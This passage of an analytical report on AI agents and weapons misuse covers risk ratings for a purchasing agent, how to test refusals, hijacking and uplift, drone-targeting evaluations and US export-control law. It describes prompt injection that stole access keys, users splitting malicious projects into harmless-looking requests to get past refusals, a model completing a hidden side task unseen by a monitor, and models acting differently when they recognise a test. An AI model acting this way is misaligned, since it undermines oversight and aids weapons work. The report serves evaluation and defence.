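Robots, drones and automated laboratories turn a model's output into movement or material. Chhabra and colleagues describe Amazon warehouse robots that unload, sort and fetch goods following instructions in ordinary language. Most such work has nothing to do with weapons, but these machines can do physical work that software alone cannot. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that its simulated drone flights cannot replace tests on real hardware. An agent that can machine a part or fly a test aircraft may therefore deserve a higher rating than a more capable model that only writes text.

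An automated laboratory could run an experiment, read the result and plan the next one, with fewer people seeing the work in between. This risk is still prospective. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, procured biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen. That finding does not show what a person could do by directing such a laboratory, so anyone rating this route has to rely mostly on reasoning about what the equipment can do.

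Cameras and microphones create more ways to influence the agent. Rescorla cites researchers who fooled a facial recognition system with a pair of glasses and made an image classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Attackers can also hide instructions in images or sound. For a drone or robot, the list of who can influence it must therefore include anyone who can put an object in front of its camera.

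Physical mistakes are harder to reverse than mistakes in code, because a company can't take back a part that a customer has already collected. But physical work leaves more traces, because it uses up stock, occupies machines and requires somebody to load them. A laboratory or workshop that runs overnight without staff loses some of that advantage.

### Tools added after launch

Six months after launch, the distributor connects its agent to a workshop whose automated machines make parts from customers' drawings. It also adds a tool that lets the agent write and run short programs to calculate what size of pump a customer needs. The workshop connection makes manufacturing the weapon a possible stage, and the calculation tool becomes the first entry in the software row.

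Changes like these are easy to overlook. Rescorla explains that tools come with their own descriptions, so a developer can add a tool without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to models. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's purchasing scenario, the company checked the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents later trusted whatever it produced.

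The distributor should review the map whenever it adds a tool, raises the spending limit, changes the model or admits a new group of users. The Australian guidance also advises testing agents again when their tools, models or access change.

### Rating the routes

Severity is the worst plausible result if the route works. Uplift is how much the agent adds to what that particular actor could already do. For example, the calculation tool could write control software for a missile, but it adds little because much better coding agents are commercially available. Testing can replace these first guesses with measurements, including how often a hijacking attempt succeeds.

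For the last rating, the company should write down who would notice the diversion and when, or "nobody" if it cannot name a person. Monitoring counts only if somebody reads the alerts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

This is also where judging requests one at a time does the most damage. Suppose one new customer orders motors, another orders batteries and a third orders cameras. A salesperson who sees one order has no reason to worry, but someone who sees all three going to the same address might have one. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Orchestration shows up across a series of actions, so the company should rate the whole project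 a route would allow.

The distributor should keep the three ratings separate, because multiplying them could give a possible catastrophe that somebody might notice the same score as a petty theft that would go unnoticed. In the table, machining a weapon part and searching for defence sites need attention first, because both are severe, the agent contributes a lot to them, and they might go unnoticed.

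| Route | Stage of weapons work | Severity | What the agent adds | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive customer has a weapon part machined | Making the weapon | High | A lot: turns a drawing into a part | Workshop staff, if they know the customer and the purpose |
| Deceptive customer buys weapon parts in small orders | Procurement | High | A lot: finds suppliers and compares quotes | Sales staff, if they compare orders across accounts |
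| Deceptive customer asks why a part failed in a weapons test | Test analysis | Medium | Some: replaces a specialist's advice | Nobody |
| Deceptive customer uses the calculation tool for weapons software | Software | High | Little: better coding agents are on sale | The model provider, if it keeps and checks the requests |
| Hijacker makes the agent send out controlled drawings | Design | High | A lot: opens files the hijacker cannot reach | IT staff, if they check outgoing files |
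| Hijacker redirects an order | Procurement | Medium | Some: gives access to goods without an account | The customer, when the goods fail to arrive |
| Insider searches for defence customers' delivery sites | Targeting information | High | A lot: searches records the insider cannot open | Nobody, unless a manager reviews searches |
| Key thief orders parts as an existing customer | Procurement | High | A lot: supplies a trusted name as well as purchasing help | The customer, when the invoice arrives |

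## How to test whether a system would help, and how much

The ratings in the distributor's table are guesses. To replace them with measurements, the company has to test whether the model can do the task, whether it will do so when asked, whether an outsider can make it do so, and whether its help gets real people further than they would get without it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that refuses every request for missile software may still be able to write it. Even a model that writes such software well may add nothing for an engineer who already has a capable team.

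| Question | How to test it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task? (capability) | Set the task with safeguards off and score the product | Whether a customer could get this help |
| Will it? (refusal) | Ask for prohibited work with all safeguards on | Whether the help would be any good |
| Can outsiders make it? (resistance to hijacking) | Put test instructions in material the agent reads and watch what it does | What an account holder could get from it |
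| Does it help people? (uplift) | Give the agent to some people at random and compare them with the rest | How other users or newer models would do |

Testers need to turn the safeguards off to measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. To measure refusals, they need to test the system as customers use it, with the safeguards on, including classifiers, account checks and the deployer's own instructions and tools. A provider's results for the model alone may therefore not hold for the deployer's agent.

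### Finding people and steering drones

Anthropic's September 2026 evaluations measure how well AI models can locate people from scraps of information and write software for conventional weapons. They compare four Claude models with open-weights models, mainly Kimi K3.

The test of linking social media accounts had 200 tasks about two invented protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models also had to pick out the people an investigator would care about. Mythos Preview linked accounts best. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when people had concealed their identities better. The posts were noticeably artificial, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models rather than to estimate how they would perform on real data.

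In the photo test, models had to work out where people had taken 6,000 social media pictures, without a search tool or location data. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 47 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. Opus 5's median error was less than half of Kimi K3's, but the two were close to equal for finding a house, which requires much greater accuracy. Opus 5 placed 18.0% of the photos within 1 km and Kimi K3 placed 16.7%. Testers should decide which score corresponds to the harm before they run the test.

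Anthropic notes that both Mythos models beat the top players of the geography game GeoGuessr, whose median error was 151 km. This comparison is loose because the players saw different images, taken from streets, and could look around in them.

A third test asked models to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of each user's posts. The median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 31 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. The dataset has been public since 2010, so the models might have remembered it. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than always guessing New York. Anyone who tests a model on published material should run a check like this.

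The weapons tests covered the simulated quadcopter's flight software. The table gives the share of flights that succeeded.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a car, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
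| Drop a payload within 5 m of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop a payload within 5 m of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Kimi K3, the downloadable model, had more than two-thirds of Opus 5's success rate at dropping a payload on a moving target, but the car tests alone would have made it look nearly useless for this work. No model could consistently hit a car that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

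The average for the car tests covers 540 launches per model (five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings), including early launches when the model was still correcting its code. A weapons developer would use only the final version, which may perform better than the average. Anthropic's test of navigation with unreliable GPS avoids this by giving the model twelve flights to develop its software and then scoring it on five new ones. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5 stopped within 5 m of its destination on about a third of the flights. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 m away. Every model failed the hardest setting.

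Anthropic calls these scores a floor, because the models worked without the internet or a human colleague. That is fair for their software skills but less convincing for their ability to produce a working weapon, since the simulated camera and scenery were much simpler than real ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly.

### From the simulator to a real drone

Drone-Bench tests whether a model can make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic says its partner Andon Labs consulted it when building the benchmark but ran the benchmark without giving Anthropic access. That lowers the risk that Anthropic trained its models on the answers.

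Andon Labs split the job into five tasks: building a map from video, working out where the drone is, navigating between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph and following them. It ran 15 models from three developers through simulated versions of these tasks. The baseline was software that its own staff had written with coding agents, on the grounds that few engineers now work without them.

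Claude Fable 5, the best model, met the standard on everything except the map, where it reached a little under half the standard. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did, but it also mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Testing the parts separately shows how close a model is to completing the whole mission. A test of the whole mission would have recorded only a failure, and then a sudden success once some later model could draw the map.

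Drone-Bench also compares a model's best run with its average. Models reached the standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but even Fable 5's average reached it on only three. Average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. The average matters to a company selling a security drone, because customers will not accept one that works only occasionally, but someone writing weapons software can run the model ten times and keep the best result. The benchmark covers only slow flight on one floor of one office with a few people, so it is still weak evidence about flight in a crowd or on a battlefield.

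### Why a refusal rate misleads

AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) was an early test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. It gave them 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and scored whether they refused and, if not, whether they completed the task. Leading models of the time complied surprisingly often, even when nobody tried to trick them. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The tasks also stated their harmful purpose openly, which the users in the documented weapons cases took care not to do.

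A good overall score can hide a weakness in one setting. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, rates Claude Opus 4.6 as comparable to the best recent models in how often it cooperates with harmful requests. It also reports that the model gave small-scale help with chemical weapons in computer-use tests, but it gives no rate or number of trials, so readers cannot tell whether such help was rare or routine. The finding is still a good reason to test an agent separately in every setting where it works. Anthropic also found that better instructions made Opus 4.6 less over-eager when coding but not when operating a graphical interface.

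Counting single requests can also make a system look more effective than it is, because the count can miss harmful projects split into ordinary-looking requests. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but that rate left out the ordinary-looking requests into which he had split his projects. According to Anthropic, he used Claude to build fake login pages and a Windows program that logged keystrokes and took screenshots.

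Other cases in the same report follow this pattern. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese surveillance operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. It refused Iranian security units' requests for explicit profiling or propaganda but fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. The safeguards blocked many of the Yemen cell's requests, but the cell still got as far as a launch.

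A better test gives the testers a whole project and measures how much of it they finish. They should be free to spread the work over several sessions and accounts and to reword requests the agent refuses, as real users do. A specialist then judges the assembled product, and the testers record how long the work took and whether anyone at the company noticed. Nobody has to design or buy a weapon. The distributor could list some harmless parts, treat them as prohibited during the test, and see whether testers posing as customers can get quotes for all of them. It should also run legitimate projects, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass.

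The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, and Anthropic found that this moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic responded by using the real set-up of its coding agent, basing scenarios on actual work and filtering out unrealistic messages. The distributor can make its tests realistic more easily, by basing them on its own old emails and order forms.

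### Testing for hijacking

Refusal scores don't show whether an agent resists hijacking, because in a hijacking the harmful instruction doesn't come from the account holder. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, covers malicious use and prompt injection in separate sections, and divides the injection tests into tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. It also reports tests against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after a failure. A fixed set of old attacks would mostly measure whether the developer had already seen them.

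One successful attack matters more than a long record of blocked ones, as a criminal case shows. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking actor planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the access keys the system held for several AI providers. The actor then tried the same method, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Because the first victim was a test environment, a company that tests its agent for hijacking should use dummy keys, dummy files and an account that cannot spend real money.

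The test should score what the agent does, so an agent that flags a suspicious instruction but still sends out the drawing fails. For the distributor, the obvious targets are a fake drawing marked as controlled and a fake order that somebody tries to redirect.

It also matters whether a monitor would catch a hijacked agent in the act. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job. The model did this undetected 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic ran the test to find out whether a model with its own bad intentions could hide them, but a hijacked agent would need the same skill. The test used consistent monitoring, and an unmonitored agent would go undetected far more often. Anthropic also made only light efforts to get the best performance out of the model.

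### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the distributor's testers make 300 independent attempts to divert the agent, and the safeguards stop every one. Call the true chance that an attempt gets through p. The chance of stopping 300 in a row is then (1 − p)^300. To find the highest p that is still compatible with this clean record at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

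If no trial fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

One per cent sounds small, but a real user can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Even if an agent passes all 300 tests, the testers can't rule out that it would give in to a patient user more than half the time.

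Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but in practice they rarely are. Three hundred rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single trial. A real user who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of succeeding. On the other hand, some requests will fail however often somebody repeats them, and if a company suspends accounts after five suspicious attempts, a user can't make a hundred from one account. The testers should check whether that suspension works and whether the user can continue from a new account.

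### Does it help real people?

The strongest public evidence on uplift comes from a randomized laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

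The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). On the task most favourable to AI, growing cells, 68.8% of AI users succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further before they stopped, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

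This result is a reason to treat alarming test scores with caution. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The results most likely differ because a written plan leaves out the manual work, where many novices get stuck. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 also found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures.

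The null result does not rule out a sizeable effect, even for the people in the trial. Only nine of them finished the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the 6.6% rate more than half the time. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

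The models have also changed. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. The participants in the trial mostly asked questions and then did the work by hand. An agent that can run an analysis and check its own answer might have caught some of the mistakes that held them back.

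A trial with novices doesn't measure how much a system helps skilled users. A virologist already knows how to grow cells, and may mainly want help with data analysis, experimental design or a grant application. Most of the users in the documented cases wanted this kind of help. Many of them would have finished the task anyway, so a trial has to measure time and quality as well as completion. Anthropic's investigators look at speed, scale and depth when they judge uplift in cyber attacks, but they have no control group in a real case.

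A company that sells a coding agent could run such a trial with a harmless task, such as steadying a survey drone in a crosswind. It could recruit experienced engineers, give its agent to a randomly chosen half, and record how many hours each engineer took. The other half should have the best tools a banned customer could still get, including open-weights models, because giving them only a search engine would exaggerate the uplift. The distributor cannot afford a trial on the scale of the laboratory's, but it can time twenty buyers as they source the same list of parts with and without the agent. That would be enough to reveal a large difference, though not a small one.

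### What a sound test report contains

A test report should state the model and version tested, the tools and permissions it had, its standing instructions, the safeguards that were on, and the date of the test. Results from before the distributor's agent was connected to the workshop don't show whether a customer could use it to get a weapon part machined.

The report also needs the number of independent attempts, the range of uncertainty, and both the average and the best run. It should explain how hard the testers tried, what skills they had, and how much time and help they were given, because a low score can mean that the test was weak. Anthropic put little trust in one of its results for Opus 4.6 because its testing had clearly failed to show what the model could do.

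Before testing, the company should decide which results would lead it to delay a launch or remove a tool. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad score. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. A company can similarly file its pass mark with its board or an outside reviewer.

Readers also need to know who ran the tests. Anthropic designed most of the weapons evaluations described here and ran them on its own models, which is a reason for others to repeat them. Andon Labs controls Drone-Bench, which gives that test some independence from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and Anthropic points out that governments know more than companies about what hostile groups are planning. Outside testers may need details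 that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its sabotage report, offered them to some external reviewers, and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Companies could handle weapons tests the same way, publishing the scores but restricting access to the methods.

The distributor's entry on customers who buy weapon parts in small orders might read as follows, with invented figures: "Four testers with purchasing experience posed as customers and tried to source 40 harmless stand-in lists, using several accounts each. They obtained complete quotes for 9 lists (23%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 38%). Sales staff noticed 2 of the 9. All safeguards were on. The testers had two days per list and did not try to place orders."

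## Working out whether export controls apply

A company can export weapons technology without shipping physical goods. If its agent writes missile code for a user abroad, sending that code to the user's screen may be an export.

US law matters most here because American companies make many of the leading commercial models. It has two main sets of export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related items on the US Munitions List.

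A company can ask what the user received, whether it is on a control list, whether somebody has already published it, whether it reached a foreign person, who exported it, and what that party knew. An unlisted item still needs checking, because some rules apply to unlisted items, or to services, when the purpose is a weapon.

### What the user receives

A user might receive a copy of the model, access to it, or its output. A copy means the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Customers of commercial agents rarely get the weights. They send requests to the provider's servers, and the agent returns text or code or takes actions.

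US regulators have traditionally treated hosted software as a service. Unlike someone who receives a program, someone who uses it over the internet cannot copy it, study it or keep using it after the seller cuts them off. Latham & Watkins (2026) trace BIS's attempts to apply export rules to the cloud back to 2009. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's advice that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

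That advice only partly fits AI agents. A customer who rents a server mostly gets back the results of their own programs, but an agent can give a customer a design they did not already have. So even if a company is right that access to its agent is not an export, a particular reply could still be an export of controlled technology.

Congress has considered controlling remote access itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*) would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It covers both negligent and deliberate access but does not change the mental state required for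 a criminal conviction. Supporters such as FDD Action mainly want to stop foreign adversaries from renting chips they cannot buy (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). However, the bill's definition is not limited to chips and could also cover a hosted model.

The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, and WilmerHale still called it "proposed" in mid-November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence package. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according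 to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

BIS has acted on rented computing power without waiting for Congress. Its new rule took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone who asks a hosted agent to write flight code uses far less computing power than that.

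The rule still makes the old cloud advice less safe. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), BIS now maintains that supplying such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which many in the industry had not understood. A provider whose compliance plan relies only on the argument that it sells a service should have a lawyer review the plan again.

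### Whether the output is on a list or already public

The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, among other activities. For most entries on the control list, the information must also be "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the performance that puts the item on the list. Code that gives a missile its accuracy could meet that test, while code that steadies any small aircraft in a crosswind often would not.

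The ITAR define "technical data" as information required to design, build, test or operate a defence article, and software directly related to one. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. An agent can therefore explain how a feedback loop works without producing technical data, but it may produce technical data if it tunes one for a particular missile.

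The definitions depend on content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote the answer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute of whether models produce controlled information. The institute worked with an ITAR specialist and asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one weapons category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, and the institute has not published the categories. The test is good evidence that models can produce controlled information, but it does not measure how often they do.

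Published information is generally exempt from export controls. To qualify under the EAR, it must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The ITAR exemption covers a narrower list of sources, including bookshops, public libraries and university research of the kind that is ordinarily published. Information on a public website may therefore be exempt under the EAR but not under ITAR.

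Model developers train on large amounts of public text, so many answers will qualify as published information. But Just Security argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that replying to one customer does not publish it. Both points are right, though the second matters only when the content is new. If the model repeats a page from a public textbook, the information was already public. Cases are difficult when the parts are public but the working combination is not, which is common in engineering.

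### Who received it, who sent it and what they knew

Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

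AI companies have to apply export controls to their own staff. A foreign engineer at an American laboratory might get controlled information from a model that does not yet have its public safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans for this, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans combine logs, staff screening, training and audits.

The EAR treat as the exporter whichever US-based person or company has the power to decide whether and how an item is sent abroad. Just Security concludes that when one company both develops and runs a model, that company is the most defensible choice of exporter. The foreign user can hardly be the exporter, since they receive the information.

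It is harder to tell whether the distributor with the purchasing agent is the exporter, because it rents its model from another company. If its agent emails a controlled aircraft drawing to a customer abroad, the distributor is more likely to be the exporter, since it holds the drawing, chose the customer and gave the agent an email account. If the model writes new controlled code for that customer, the model's provider looks more like its source. The two companies should agree in their contract which export checks each will do, although the contract would not bind a regulator.

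Whether a provider's knowledge matters depends on the rule. According to Just Security, civil liability for an unauthorised export is strict, so a provider can be liable even if a user tricked the model. A criminal case generally requires a wilful violation. The end-use rules for unlisted items usually apply only if the exporter knows about the use or BIS has warned it.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and regulators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. This is awkward for AI companies because a customer may tell the agent exactly what the weapon is for in a conversation that no employee reads. It would be an exaggeration to say that the company knows everything anyone has typed into its model. But the company has more trouble claiming ignorance once a classifier has flagged the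 conversation, or if it keeps a customer on zero data retention after several warnings, even though there are ordinary privacy reasons for such contracts.

### When the purpose of the work brings in the rules

End-use controls can apply to a product as ordinary as a pump. The EAR require a licence for any item subject to them if the exporter knows that it will be used in certain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons activities. A similar rule covers items for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km in listed countries, which include Yemen, China and Russia. The licence requirement still applies if the exporter knows of a rocket project there but cannot determine the rocket's range. Other rules cover specified military and military-intelligence uses.

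Published information is not subject to the EAR, so these item-based controls do not apply to it, but a separate rule on US persons can. That rule restricts Americans and American companies from supporting nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, even if no US-controlled item is involved. Support includes performing a service that the person knows may assist the programme. The rule also covers work for military-intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China and Russia.

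Selling access rather than software would not be a defence for an AI provider that knowingly continued to help a missile programme. BIS has already applied the rule to cloud services. In a policy statement in May 2025, it warned that Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model for a Chinese company if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

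This rule leaves out much of conventional weapons work. Short-range attack drones, for example, may fall below its missile threshold. ITAR covers some of this work by restricting "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design, develop, test, repair or use a defense article. Such help can count as a defense service even if it draws only on public information.

In the anti-torpedo project, Claude worked partly from public information, so a lawyer who checked only for secret data might find nothing to control. But a human consultant in California who did the same work for a Chinese manufacturer would have had a serious ITAR problem. It is less clear whether a company "furnishes assistance" when its software does the work at a stranger's request, particularly when the stranger claims to be American, as this user did.

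### The order on Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government tested how far export law reaches hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order that day to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

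Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to foreign nationals and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

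The dispute was about cyber attacks, not missiles or drones. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

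Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, the rule on military-intelligence uses, which allows BIS to inform a particular company that it needs a licence. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An "is informed" letter like this one takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

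The government withdrew the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, after a review of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The restrictions lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation, without resolving the legal question.

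Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, they had reason to stop access before debating the technical details.

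The government could also argue that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of it.

Harvard Law Review argues, however, that a user who receives an answer never sees Fable's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is similarly laborious, so treating ordinary access to a model as a release would be hard to reconcile with that exclusion.

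The letter's scope was also odd because it covered every foreign national, including Canadian civilians, whereas Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users connected with particular countries. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether the department had followed the statute's notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

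The remote-access bill also makes it harder for the government to argue that its power to control remote access was obvious all along. When its sponsors introduced the bill in the Senate, Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) stated that existing export law does not explicitly address remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. This is not conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that already exists.

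Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exemption for widely disseminated software. That argument seems weaker, because the public could use Fable but never received a copy of it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, and strongest when applied to the model's weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling their export would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The objections to treating all access as an export are stronger than the arguments for it. A company that gets such a letter should still comply while its lawyers object. A deployer should also plan for losing its model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did.

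### Can the rules work for model outputs?

Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers dangerous answers from a model, and Just Security calls it clear that the rules can apply. This reading is appealing because it would be strange if an engineer could not email a missile schematic to a customer in Yemen but an AI company could send the same schematic through a chat window. In its June order, though, Commerce listed the models themselves and did not name any controlled information they might produce, so the order offers little guidance for a case where someone has obtained the offending output.

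The objection is mostly practical. An expert may need hours to classify one technical document, while a commercial model answers an enormous number of requests a day. The result also depends on the user's nationality and location, and often the only evidence of these is what the user says. In an example from Just Security, a company may send information to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, but sharing the same information with a South African in the United States could be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia could be completely prohibited.

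The control lists cover large parts of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would be easier than classifying each one, but students and civilian engineers would lose a useful tool, and foreign users could turn to models from Chinese companies. Just Security describes a trilemma in which companies can't classify answers reliably, can't block whole subjects without ruining the product, and can't ignore the law. Neither agency had given authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

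The law may cover outputs even if complying is difficult, just as speed limits apply to a driver whose speedometer is broken. But the difficulty suggests that punishing every stray answer would be a poor use of strict liability. Just Security itself recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most dangerous technologies and judge companies by their safeguards.

Agents make part of this easier, because each answer belongs to a larger project whose purpose is often clear. A company can't classify every answer, but it can look more closely at the few projects that involve missile ranges, warheads or military customers. It should record why it concluded that a project was civilian, since a regulator may later ask what it knew.

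### Controls on model weights

For a short time, the United States had an export control specifically for model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS described as adding a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose weights the developer does not publish. The new category, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies to be suspicious if they were helping a customer from a restricted country train such a model.

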